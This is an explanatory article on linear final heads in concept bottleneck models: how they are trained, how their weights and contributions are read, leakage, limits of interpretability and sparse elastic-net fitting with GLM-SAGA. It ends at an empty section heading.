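# Linear final heads in concept bottleneck models: fitting them, reading their weights, and knowing when the reading fails

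## What a concept bottleneck model is and what its final head does

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first scores an input on a list of concepts named by people, then predicts a label from those scores alone. Given a photograph of a bird, for example, it scores concepts such as "black wings" and uses the scores to predict the species. The scores form a layer with one number per concept, called a bottleneck because all the information used to predict the label must pass through it. In an ordinary image classifier, the numbers in the layers between the pixels and the label have no names.

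Research groups built face and animal classifiers on human-named attributes as early as 2009, before the design was called a concept bottleneck model. Networks that predicted labels directly from pixels soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the design with modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 papers on such models and found that the step from concepts to label is, by a wide margin, most often a single linear layer. The weights of such a layer form a table of concepts against labels that a person can read.

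### Two parts and two tasks

Koh and colleagues write the model as f(g(x)). The concept encoder g maps the input x to one score per concept, and the final head f maps those scores to the label. For each of two tasks, they took an existing image network, resized one of its layers to have one unit per concept, and added a training loss that pushes each unit to match its concept.

One task was grading knee x-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a study of patients who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it. The label was the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, the standard measure of how severe the disease looks on an x-ray. The team merged the two lowest grades, so the label ran from 0 to 3. The concepts were ten findings that radiologists had graded on ordered scales: bone spurs at four places in the knee, sclerosis (hardened bone) at the same four, and narrowing of the joint space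 on the inner and outer sides. The team dropped eight other findings, including cysts, because at least 95% of the training x-rays did not show them.

The other task was naming birds in the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers had marked 312 yes/no attributes on each photograph, such as wing colour and beak shape. They often disagreed, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs were marked as having black wings, all of them got that label. They kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species had after the vote. In the training data, all photographs of a species therefore have the same 112 yes/no answers, whereas two x-rays with the same grade can have different findings.

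The bird model used a single linear layer as its head, and the x-ray model used a small three-layer network, so from the start the head did not have to be linear. The survey's table lists the 2020 paper as "linear", which is correct only for the bird model. With a linear head on the x-ray model, later corrections of concepts were less effective, and the team could not explain why.

### From concept scores to a label

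The bird head holds, for each species, one bias and 112 weights. To score a species it multiplies each concept score by that species' weight for the concept, adds up the products and adds the bias:

class score = bias + (weight 1 × concept score 1) + … + (weight 112 × concept score 112)

Each product is the contribution of one concept. With 200 species the whole head comes to 22,400 weights and 200 biases.

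Class scores can be any size, positive or negative, so a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total over all classes. The probabilities sum to one and depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change them.

For example, a head might have two species, two concepts and no biases. The weights for "crow" are +3 on "black wings" and −2 on "red belly", and the weights for "cardinal" are −2 and +3. A photograph gets concept scores of 0.9 for black wings and 0.1 for red belly. The class score for crow is 2.7 − 0.2 = 2.5, and for cardinal it is −1.8 + 0.3 = −1.5. The softmax converts this gap of 4 into a probability of 98% for crow.

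The x-ray model needs no softmax. Koh and colleagues treated the grade as a quantity to estimate, so the head outputs a single number.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Independent training fits the encoder and the head separately. The encoder learns to predict concepts from images, and the head learns to predict labels from the true concepts that people annotated. The head receives the encoder's imperfect predictions only when the model is in use.

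Sequential training fits the encoder first and freezes it. It then fits the head on the encoder's predicted scores, so the head can adapt to the encoder's systematic errors.

Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error, where the developer chooses λ. As λ shrinks to zero, the concept error stops affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary network. Increasing λ brings the result closer to that of sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose a λ of 1 for x-rays and 0.01 for birds.

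| Training | What the head learns from | X-ray error (in grades) | Bird error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | True concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | Scores from a frozen encoder | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | Scores from an encoder still in training | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The x-ray figures are root mean square errors on the 0–3 scale. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on x-rays. On birds, it reduced accuracy by about seven percentage points with independent or sequential training. Joint training recovered most of that loss because it lets the encoder adjust the concepts to help predict the label.

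If training distorts the concept scores, correcting them by hand can make the label predictions worse. Such an intervention replaces a predicted concept score with a corrected value and recomputes the label. When the experimenters corrected all ten x-ray concepts, the independently trained model did best, as one would expect, since its head had learned from true concepts. A jointly trained model with λ at 0.01 did slightly worse after the corrections than before, because its head had learned to use scores that no longer matched the concepts' names.

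Independent training needs concept labels to fit both the encoder and the head, and many projects have none, which can rule it out even for people who want to inspect the head. Knab and colleagues found no dominant training scheme in the literature.

### What a concept score can be

The simplest kind of concept score is binary, with 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. A probability between 0 and 1 can also represent uncertainty. A concept logit is that probability converted to an unbounded scale, where 0 corresponds to 50% and 4 to about 98%. Many recent models instead use a similarity score, which measures how well an image matches a phrase.

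Whether the head takes concept probabilities or logits affects both what a weight means and how a person intervenes. A weight of 2 can add at most 2 to a class score when it multiplies a probability, but it adds 8 when it multiplies a logit of 4. To correct a probability, a person types in 0 or 1. Logits have no natural values for "present" and "absent", so for the sequential and joint bird models, whose heads took logits, Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of that concept's training logits for "present" and the 5th for "absent". When they connected a joint model's head to probabilities instead, interventions worked better, but the error before any intervention rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

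*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) calls a model "hard" if its head accepts only binary concepts and "soft" if it accepts probabilities. Hard models tend to be less accurate, partly because the probabilities in a soft model can carry information beyond the concepts they stand for.

### Concepts without human labels

Both of the 2020 tasks relied on people to label the concepts, which is slow and expensive, and later work mostly avoids it. *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a short survey by Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), describes the usual method. The developer takes concepts from a knowledge base, a list of common English words or a language model such as GPT-3, then scores each concept with CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one vector space so that matching pairs lie close together.

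In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) prompted GPT-3 for 500 sentences about each class, cut them into short phrases, deleted the class names, and selected phrases that were varied and typical of few classes. Each concept's score is the dot product of CLIP's vectors for the image and the phrase. CLIP needs no further training, so only the linear head learns from the labelled images. Across 11 datasets, the model averaged 85.7% accuracy with all the training data, against 87.4% for a linear classifier placed directly on CLIP's unnamed image features. With one training image per class, the concept model reached 63.4% and the linear classifier 51.7%.

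Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, asked GPT-3 for the features that identify each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They filtered out long phrases, near-duplicates and anything too close to a class name. They then trained a layer on top of an existing image network so that each unit rises and falls with CLIP's score for its concept. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the model reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the original network. It used 4,505 concepts, so connecting every concept to every class would take about 4.5 million weights. The team set most of them to zero because nobody could read that many.

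Some newer work returns to yes/no labels but doesn't get them from human annotators. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) takes them from OWLv2, an object detector that can search for objects by name.

All of these methods make concepts easy to obtain, but no person checks that a given picture really shows "a spotted head". The accuracy of a concept's name then depends on how well another model matches words to images.

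### Leakage

Leakage is information about the label or other concepts that the concept scores carry but the true concept values do not. Havasi and colleagues illustrate it with an animal classifier that has the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concepts cannot separate them. But suppose the encoder gives cats a slightly higher probability for "fur" than for "tail", and gives dogs the reverse. A linear head can then tell the animals apart with a positive weight on "fur" and a negative weight on "tail" for the class "cat", and anyone who reads those weights will conclude that having a tail is evidence against being a cat. Joint training encourages leakage, but *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that it also happens when the encoder finishes training before the label is used.

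*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful when the concept list omits something the task needs, such as "scales" for recognising reptiles. This is a reasonable argument for allowing leakage to improve accuracy, and perhaps interventions, but the reading of the weight on "tail" still fails.

### What it means to inspect a head

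People call these models "interpretable" rather freely, so it helps to fix what a reader should be able to get from the head. Koh and colleagues begin with a radiologist who wants to know whether the model took the joint space to be too narrow, and whether its grade would change if she told it about a bone spur. Knab and colleagues add debugging, meaning the search for the faulty part of a model that makes mistakes. Put together, these give four questions that a reader of an inspectable head can answer:

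1. Which concepts count for a class, and which count against it?
2. How much did each concept count in this one case?
3. What would the label be if someone corrected a concept score?
4. If the model relies on the wrong thing, what should a person alter?

We can answer all four questions for the made-up bird head with arithmetic. Black wings raise the crow's class score and a red belly lowers it. In the photograph, black wings added 2.7 to that score and the hint of a red belly took away 0.2. If a birder sees that the dark wings were only a shadow and sets the black-wings score to 0, the class scores become −0.2 for crow and 0.3 for cardinal, and the answer changes to cardinal at 62%. If black wings shouldn't count toward crow at all, the birder can change the weight of 3 instead. With a three-layer head, the birder could still correct the input and run the head again, but no single number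 in that head sets how much black wings count toward crow.

An answer to the third question is about the model, not the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. If so, correcting the model's score for swelling can make the predicted grade more accurate, even though reducing the swelling would not improve the arthritis.

All four questions concern the step from concepts to label. The head doesn't show how the encoder arrived at 0.9 for black wings, because the encoder is usually a deep network as opaque as any other. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) tested encoders by changing parts of the input irrelevant to a concept, and found that in many models the concept's score changed. An encoder might, for instance, score "red fruit" by the presence of a fruit bowl.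 The head's weights would still correctly show that "red fruit" raised the class score for "apple", but they wouldn't show that the encoder had relied on the bowl.

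## Why a linear head can be read

In symbols, the class score that a linear head computes for class k is

z_k = b_k + Σ_j w_kj c_j

where c_j is the score of concept j, w_kj is its weight for class k, b_k is the bias, and Σ_j means "add up over all concepts". Several useful properties follow from this line alone, whatever the data and however the developer trained the head.

### What follows from the formula

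Each concept score appears in exactly one term of the sum. Concept j contributes w_kj c_j, which depends on no other concept, and the contributions plus the bias add up exactly to the class score. A head that also contained the product of two concept scores would lack this property. If webbed feet and a hooked beak together raised a class score by 2 and neither changed it alone, the head would not determine how much of the 2 to attribute to the feet. Assigning a number to each concept would require choosing a rule for splitting the 2.

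Raising c_j by one unit changes z_k by w_kj, whatever the photograph shows and whatever the other concept scores are. In a deep network, the effect of raising an input can be positive for one bird and negative for another. People often explain deep networks with gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as one input changes slightly. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, point out that people usually want to know what happens if a feature disappears or changes a lot, which a gradient shows only if the network is nearly linear over a change of that size. In a linear head, the gradient for concept j is w_kj everywhere, so it correctly predicts the effect of a change of any size.

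A concept's effect per unit keeps the same sign, but its contribution can change sign because some concept scores can be negative. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) describes an image classifier whose linear head takes standardised scores, which fall below zero when the response to a concept is weaker than usual. If webbing has a negative weight for "hawk", less webbing than usual in a photograph can raise the "hawk" score, because a negative score times a negative weight is positive.

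Corrections are just as simple. If a person changes a concept score from c_j to c_j′, the class score changes by exactly

w_kj × (c_j′ − c_j)

and the effects of several corrections add up. Madsen and colleagues turn this into a formal requirement that they call agreement: an explanation must predict, within a stated tolerance, how much an intervention will change the output before anyone carries it out. They note that an additive concept bottleneck meets the requirement with a tolerance of zero.

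The last property concerns the choice between two classes. The softmax gives class k the probability e^(z_k) divided by a total over all classes. Dividing the probability of class k by that of class l cancels the total and leaves e^(z_k − z_l). The logarithm of this ratio, known as the log-odds, is therefore

log(p_k / p_l) = z_k − z_l = (b_k − b_l) + Σ_j (w_kj − w_lj) c_j

Only the difference between the two classes' weights matters here. A concept with a weight of 2 for both gulls and ducks doesn't help separate them. A concept with a positive weight for gulls counts against gulls when they are compared with any class that has a larger weight for it.

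### A gull, a hawk and a robin

Suppose a head has three classes, three concepts and no biases. Its weights on webbed feet, hooked beak and red breast are (2, 0.5, −1) for gull, (−1.5, 2.5, −0.5) for hawk and (−1, −1, 3) for robin. The encoder gives a photograph the concept scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1.

| Class | Webbed feet (0.9) | Hooked beak (0.4) | Red breast (0.1) | Class score | Probability (rounded) |
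| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gull | 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 1.9 | 87% |
| Hawk | −1.35 | 1.0 | −0.05 | −0.4 | 9% |
| Robin | −0.9 | −0.4 | 0.3 | −1.0 | 5% |

The three exponentials are e^1.9 ≈ 6.69, e^−0.4 ≈ 0.67 and e^−1.0 ≈ 0.37. They total about 7.72, and 6.69 divided by 7.72 gives the 87% for gull.

Webbed feet account for most of this result. We can compare gull with hawk by subtracting the hawk's weights from the gull's, which gives (3.5, −2, −0.5). Multiplying these differences by the concept scores gives 3.15, −0.8 and −0.05, which sum to 2.3. The odds in favour of gull are therefore e^2.3, or about 10 to 1. Without the 3.15 from webbed feet, the odds would favour hawk.

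Now a birder sees in the photograph that the supposed webbing is mud. She sets webbed feet to 0, a correction of −0.9. The gull score falls by 1.8 to 0.1, the hawk score rises by 1.35 to 0.95, and the robin score rises by 0.9 to −0.1. The softmax turns these scores into about 56% hawk, 24% gull and 20% robin.

We can use the same numbers to check which corrections would have changed the prediction to hawk. Raising hooked beak from 0.4 to 1 cuts the gull's lead of 2.3 by 1.2, and raising red breast from 0.1 to 1 cuts it by another 0.45. The total is only 1.65, so as long as webbed feet stays at 0.9, no correction of the other two concepts within the range 0 to 1 will put hawk ahead of gull.

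Contributions add up in class scores but not in probabilities. Removing the webbed feet raises the probability of hawk from 9% to 56%, a gain of about 48 percentage points. If the birder instead raises only hooked beak to 1, the probability goes from 9% to 25%, a gain of about 16 points. Making both corrections raises it to 85%, a gain of about 77 points, which is more than the 64 points the separate gains add up to. The hawk's class score rises by the sum of its two separate increases, 1.35 + 1.5 = 2.85.

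A concept can add to a class's score even as the probability of that class falls. Raising hooked beak to 1 adds 0.3 to the gull's class score, but the probability of gull falls from 87% to 74% because the hawk's class score rises by five times as much. A statement such as "the beak added 10% to the probability of gull" therefore has no fixed meaning in this kind of model, because the change in probability depends on the other classes and on the order in which someone considers the concepts.

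### One set of numbers for the whole model and for one case

The weights of a linear head provide both global explanations, which describe a model's behaviour in general, and local ones, which account for a single prediction. With most models, each kind of explanation needs its own method.

The table of weights is the global explanation. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) uses it this way for a model that grades pain in sheep by scoring named facial states, such as a flat or rotated ear, in photographs. Because the head is linear, the table gives the effect of every facial state on every pain level. However, the scores within each region of the face sum to one, so the weights are determined only up to a constant per region.

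The Shapley value is a popular general-purpose method for local explanations. It comes from game theory, where it was designed to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. To explain a class score, we start with no information about the photograph, so our best guess is the average class score. We then reveal the concept scores one at a time and note how much each one changes the expected class score. A concept's Shapley value is the average of its changes over all possible orders of revealing the scores.

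Write m_j for the average score of concept j and suppose that the concepts are statistically independent. If S is the set of concepts revealed so far, the expected class score is

b_k + Σ_(j in S) w_kj c_j + Σ_(j not in S) w_kj m_j

Revealing concept j moves its term from the second sum to the first. The average m_j gives way to the actual score c_j, and nothing else in the formula changes. The expected class score therefore changes by

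w_kj × (c_j − m_j)

This amount is the same whichever concepts came before, so averaging over orders doesn't change it, and it equals the Shapley value. For an arbitrary head on 112 concepts, an exact calculation involves 2^112 (about 5 × 10^33) sets of revealed concepts, while a linear head needs one subtraction and one multiplication per concept.

This derivation relies on the concepts being independent. If birds with webbed feet rarely have hooked beaks, then revealing the feet also lowers the expected score for the beak, and the method attributes both changes to the feet. A common variant ignores such correlations and always fills in unrevealed concepts from their overall distribution, so the simple formula holds for correlated concepts too.

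Suppose the average scores in the training photographs were 0.3 for webbed feet, 0.3 for hooked beak and 0.2 for red breast. The average class score for gull would be 0.6 + 0.15 − 0.2 = 0.55. The gull photograph then gives these values:

| Concept | Contribution to gull | Contribution at the average score | Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Webbed feet | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Hooked beak | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
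| Red breast | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.9 | 0.55 | 1.35 |

The sign for red breast has flipped. The plain contribution is −0.1 because a faint hint of red counts slightly against a gull. But this photograph shows less red than the average one, which counts in favor of a gull. Both numbers are correct, because the first is relative to a bird with no red and the second is relative to the average photograph.

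*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains predictions on the CUB birds in the second way. Its explanations put "NOT" in front of any concept that is less likely than average, so a reader can see when a missing feature supported the answer. Plain contributions don't show this evidence when scores run from 0 to 1, because a concept with a score of 0 contributes 0 to every class. The label "NOT" can be ambiguous, however. Knab and colleagues observe that a low score in many concept bottleneck models may mean that the concept is absent, that the evidence for it is weak, or that the picture doesn't show the relevant part.

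The same model uses another consequence of linearity. Its head is designed for yes/no concepts, but its encoder outputs probabilities. If a hooked beak has a 40% chance of being present, its contribution to the hawk score is 2.5 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, which averages to 1.0. Using the probability directly gives the same result, 2.5 × 0.4 = 1.0. Contributions calculated from probabilities therefore explain the expected class score exactly, and there is no need to compute the score for every combination of yes/no answers.

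Contributions can also be measured against a baseline other than the average image. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) analyses ordinary vision networks, comparing each image with an artificial one about which the network is highly uncertain. The contribution again has two factors, one that is the same for all images and one that measures how far the image departs from the baseline. Changing the baseline changes only the second factor, so anyone who reports contributions should also name the baseline.

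### Why so many models have one

Besides being readable, linear heads have practical advantages.

Fitting a linear head is an easy problem once the concept scores are fixed. The usual training loss for one image is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class y, which works out to

log(Σ_k e^(z_k)) − z_y

With fixed concept scores, every z_k is a linear function of the weights and biases. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions is convex, or roughly bowl-shaped, and subtracting another linear function keeps it convex. A convex loss has no local minimum worse than its global minimum, so the fitting procedure can't get stuck in a poor solution. This guarantee holds for independent and sequential training, but not for joint training, because there the concept scores change along with the weights.

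Fitting a linear head also takes far less computing than training an image network. The encoder processes each training image once, and the developer saves the results as a table with a row per image and a column per concept. The developer then fits the head to this table, so trying another concept list or another setting takes little computing.

Finally, linear heads are often accurate enough. An ordinary image classifier already ends in a linear layer, so its earlier layers learn features that let a weighted sum separate the classes. Large pretrained networks such as CLIP supply such features for many tasks, which helps explain why the accuracy of Yang and colleagues' model was less than two percentage points below that of a linear classifier on CLIP's unnamed features.

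When each concept score is a dot product between the image's vector and a phrase's vector, the score is a weighted sum of the image features, and so is the output of a linear head on those scores. With enough sufficiently varied phrases, the head can reproduce any linear classifier on the original features. High accuracy is then expected whatever the phrases mean, so it is not evidence that the scores measure the concepts they are named after.

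### How common linear heads are

Knab and colleagues' table of the literature lists 108 works and the type of head each uses. Of these, 71 have a linear head, including one that also tries a small multilayer network. Another 16 use only multilayer networks, six use symbolic rules or programs, three use networks that operate on graphs of concepts, and three pass the concepts to a language model. The remaining nine fall under "miscellaneous".

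Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, looked at a narrower group, the main variants built on models that match images with text. Of the 14 entries in their table, 11 combine concepts linearly. One of the three exceptions is their own model, which they propose because they think the true relation between concepts and class scores is often not linear. They therefore benefit from presenting linear heads as the norm. The survey isn't subject to this bias, and its results also suggest that linear heads are the norm.

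These counts are somewhat high if "linear" means one fixed weight per concept and class. The survey lists the concept embedding models of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2022) as linear, but in those models each concept has a vector instead of a single score, and the head applies its linear layer to the vectors. Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, agrees that most interpretable models combine their concepts linearly but names concept embedding models among the exceptions. Barbiero's classification is more useful for reading weights, because a concept with a vector of, say, 16 numbers has 16 weights for each class, and none of the 16 numbers has a name.

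### Linear heads in language models

More than 80% of the surveyed works deal only with images. Of the five in the table that deal only with text, four have a linear head. One of these, by Sun and colleagues (2025), covers both classifying and generating text.

Madsen and colleagues describe the largest case, Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. Its classes are the tokens it can output, which are words and word fragments. The model uses more than 33,000 named concepts, ranging from "sports" to "dropout regularization in recurrent networks". At each position in the text, a module between the main network and the output layer gives every concept an activation between 0 and 1, which serves as the concept score.

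Each concept i also has a learned vector K_i. The module multiplies the vectors by their activations and adds them up, and the output layer takes the dot product of the result with a vector W_y for each token y. The contribution of concept i to the score of token y is therefore

activation of concept i × (K_i · W_y)

Both vectors stay fixed after training, so their dot product is a weight of the kind used in the formula for z_k. The path from named concepts to output scores is linear, as Guide Labs' equations show.

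Besides the named concepts, that path includes about three times as many unnamed ones that the model found by itself. It also includes a remainder, which is the part of the main network's internal state that neither group captures. Madsen and colleagues report that the named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6% of the size of the output scores in Steerling-8B, but this figure doesn't show how much comes from the named ones. They considered dropping the remainder, which would have brought the figure to 100% by construction, but doing so reduced capability too much in a smaller trial.

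The module computes the remainder by subtracting the concept vectors from the internal state, then adds them back to it, so during normal use the sum is the original internal state. Barbiero's 33-line version of the architecture does the subtraction and addition on consecutive lines. If the module assigned its concept activations at random, the output would be the same and only the remainder would differ. The contributions therefore sum exactly to the token's score whether or not the concepts account for it. Evidence that they do has to come from the size of the remainder, and from whether the output changes sensibly when someone edits an activation while holding the remainder fixed.

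Steerling-8B is therefore a language model with a linear concept layer and a bypass, not a concept bottleneck model in the strict sense. A reader can trust the arithmetic for each named concept, but the named concepts don't fully explain why a token appeared.

### Why linearity is not enough

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, questions the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. Lipton argues that whether it holds depends on which of several properties people mean by "interpretable".

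One of them is simulatability, which means that a person can work through the whole prediction from the inputs and weights in a reasonable time. A person can easily do this for the gull head, which has nine weights, but not for a head with thousands of concepts per class, even though each step is just as simple. Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently simulatable, and that a very large linear model can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

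Another is decomposability, which requires every input, weight and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. Linear models lose this when their inputs are anonymous or heavily engineered, and Lipton notes that they often need such inputs to compete with deep networks. Even with plain inputs, a weight can depend on which other inputs the model includes. In Lipton's example of a flu-risk model, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity. People in those groups are more likely both to get vaccinated and to be at high risk, so a model without those inputs can make the vaccine look harmful.

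Lipton grants that linear models have algorithmic transparency, because their training provably converges to a unique solution. For a softmax head, uniqueness requires an added condition, such as a penalty on large weights, since different sets of weights can give identical predictions. But this property does little to help a radiologist who wants to know why the model graded a knee as severe.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) supports the common claim with a proof. It calls one class of models more interpretable than another if questions about why a model classified a particular input as it did take less computation to answer. Under this definition, linear models are strictly more interpretable than neural networks, assuming that P ≠ NP, a standard conjecture about which problems computers can solve efficiently. The gull example shows why this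 is plausible. With a linear head, a program can find the fewest corrections that would put hawk ahead of gull by ranking the concepts by how far each can shift the log-odds and correcting them from the top until hawk leads. In a general network, the effect of one correction can depend on all the others, so the program may have to search through combinations.

The proof and Lipton's objection are compatible because the proof is about computers and the objection is about people. A computer can answer such questions about a linear head with thousands of concepts almost immediately, which is valuable for auditing, but a person looking at the same head still can't understand it as a whole. Linearity makes each part of the head simple for a person, and two further conditions determine whether the parts amount to an explanation.

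A linear head must have few terms to be readable. Bénard and colleagues cite a replication study of an early CLIP-based model that sorted photographs into ten classes. The model's head had about 500 nonzero weights, or around 50 concepts per class, and they call such a model "hardly explainable". They repeat an earlier recommendation of about five concepts per class, which a developer can approach by making the head sparse.

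Reading the head also requires inputs whose meanings match their names. Madsen and colleagues classify leakage as a failure of semantic faithfulness, because the concept's activation encodes information that its description doesn't cover. The contribution can still be causally faithful, meaning it correctly predicts how the output changes when someone changes the activation.

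## Fitting a linear head that a person can take in

To keep a linear head small, developers fit it so that most of its weights are exactly zero. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) worked out how to do this for large networks in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, and developers of concept bottleneck models later adopted their method.

They took trained networks that had no concepts and replaced the last layer with a sparse one. In the image network ResNet-50, the original last layer combines 2,048 unnamed features into a score for each class. On ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class preserved most of the accuracy. In their main comparison, the sparse layer classified 72.2% of the test images correctly, against 74.0% for the original. The loss was larger on a task of classifying ten kinds of places, where accuracy fell from 83.3% to 77.4%.

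For a concept bottleneck model, the procedure is:

1. Train the encoder and freeze it.
2. Choose the form of the concept scores, and save the scores of every training image.
3. Standardise the scores.
4. Fit the head with an elastic-net penalty at many strengths, starting from one that sets every weight to zero.
5. Pick one of the resulting heads, using images held out from training.
6. Report its accuracy together with its number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of nonzero weights per class.

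### The frozen encoder and the form of the scores

If the encoder is frozen, the developer can fit many heads to the same saved table of concept scores. After saving the outputs of the image network and CLIP, Oikarinen and colleagues trained the rest of their model in less than four hours on each of five datasets, including ImageNet.

Freezing the encoder also keeps the penalty meaningful. If the encoder were still training, it could double a concept's scores while the head halved that concept's weight. The class scores would stay the same, and the penalty would fall without the head becoming any simpler.

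The form of the scores matters most when people will correct them. Koh and colleagues found that giving a joint bird model's head probabilities instead of logits made interventions work better but raised the error by 2.5 percentage points.

They suspect that the sigmoid, the function that turns logits into probabilities, raised the error. It is nearly flat at both ends, which makes it harder to train an encoder through it. A frozen encoder doesn't have this problem, so probabilities may reduce accuracy less in the procedure above, but the experiment covered only a joint model. If users will make corrections, it is worth fitting one head on logits and another on probabilities, then comparing them before and after some corrections.

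### Standardising

The penalty applies equally to all weights, so the scale of the scores matters. Suppose one concept's similarity scores typically vary by 0.02 between images and another's by 0.1. The first concept needs a weight five times as large to have the same influence on the label, so the penalty would tend to remove it sooner merely because its scores are on a smaller scale.

To avoid this, the developer standardises each score by subtracting the concept's average over the training images, m_j, and dividing by its standard deviation, s_j, which measures how far scores typically lie from the average. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical reason to do this, which is that the usual fitting program assumes standardised inputs.

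A weight now gives the effect of raising a concept by one standard deviation, and the contribution of concept j to class k becomes

w_kj × (c_j − m_j) / s_j

This contribution is zero for an image with an average score, so contributions are relative to the average image, as Shapley values are. *Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) computes contributions this way for a model that also locates each concept in the image.

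Scores below average become negative, which again leads to "NOT" concepts in explanations. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) counted these concepts among the five largest contributions to each prediction on the CUB birds. They made up 0.6% of those contributions in *VLG-CBM*, a model that learns its concepts from an object detector's labels, compared with 23% in the model of Oikarinen and colleagues.

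Standardised weights are easy to misread for rare concepts. If 1% of the training images show webbed feet and the scores are 0 or 1, the standard deviation s_j is about 0.1. The standardised score is then about 10 when webbed feet are present and −0.1 when they are absent. A weight of 0.3 looks small in a table but adds about 3 to the class score whenever the feet appear. Dividing each weight by s_j gives the effect per original unit, which here is about 3. This leaves every prediction unchanged as long as the biases are adjusted to match. The table is often clearer in the original units.

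New images need the same m_j and s_j as the training images, and so do any corrections that users type in.

### The elastic net, term by term

The elastic net chooses the weights and biases that minimise

average loss + λ × [α × Σ |w_kj| + (1 − α)/2 × Σ w_kj²]

The loss for each image is, as before, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Both sums run over all the weights, and the biases are not penalized. The strength of the penalty is λ, which is unrelated to the λ of joint training. The number α, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms in the brackets.

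The absolute-value term produces the zeros because it adds λα to the objective per unit of weight, however small the weight is. A weight therefore becomes nonzero only if moving it away from zero lowers the average loss by more than λα per unit, so a concept that helps a class only slightly keeps a weight of zero.

The squared term shrinks each weight in proportion to its size, so it never makes a weight exactly zero on its own. It is useful when concepts overlap. Suppose "orange bill" and "orange beak" have identical scores and a class needs a total weight of 2 on them. The weights (2, 0) and (1, 1) give the same predictions and the same sum of absolute values, so the first term is the same for both. The sum of squares is 4 for (2, 0) and 2 for (1, 1), so adding the squared term makes (1, 1) the better solution. More generally, the squared term makes the best set of weights unique and tends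 to give strongly correlated concepts nonzero weights together.

Oikarinen et al. and De Santis et al. both set α to 0.99, so nearly all of the penalty comes from the absolute-value term. Even so, two of the few nonzero weights in the example head would go to the same idea, which is a good reason to delete near-duplicate concepts before fitting.

### What GLM-SAGA does

Wong and colleagues wrote a program called GLM-SAGA to solve this problem. GLM stands for "generalized linear model", a family that includes softmax heads, and SAGA is an older optimisation algorithm. Ordinary neural-network software handles the absolute-value term poorly because the term's slope jumps from −λα to +λα at zero, so weights that should settle at zero keep crossing it.

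Each update in GLM-SAGA has two parts. The first is a small step that reduces the loss on a batch of images. A single batch gives only a noisy estimate of the slope of the loss over the whole training set, so the program keeps a record of the latest slope for each image. It takes the new slope for the batch, subtracts the recorded slope for the same images, and adds the average of all the records. As the weights settle, the new slopes approach the recorded ones and the noise fades, so the step size doesn't have to shrink. The slope for one image is its concept scores multiplied by one error per class, so the program stores only the errors, which take up little memory.

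The second part applies the penalty. The program moves every weight toward zero by γλα, where γ is the step size, and stops at zero if the weight would cross it. It then divides the result by 1 + γλ(1 − α). If γ and λ are both 0.1 and α is 0.99, a weight of 0.5 becomes about 0.49 and a weight of 0.006 becomes exactly 0.

The program repeats the fit for a series of penalty strengths, starting at the lowest λ that keeps every weight at zero and lowering it in about 100 steps to a thousandth of that value. Each fit starts from the previous solution, which saves most of the computation. The resulting series of heads, from empty to nearly dense, is called the regularization path. Wong and colleagues use the path to rank features roughly, since those whose weights become nonzero early tend to be the most useful for accuracy.

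For 50,000 images with 2,048 features each, GLM-SAGA computed the path in 33 minutes on a GPU, while glmnet, a standard statistics package, took almost 13 hours on a CPU. GLM-SAGA took about six hours to compute the path for ImageNet. With 2,000 images or fewer, glmnet was faster, so a project with a small medical dataset may not need GLM-SAGA.

### Picking a head and stating its NEC

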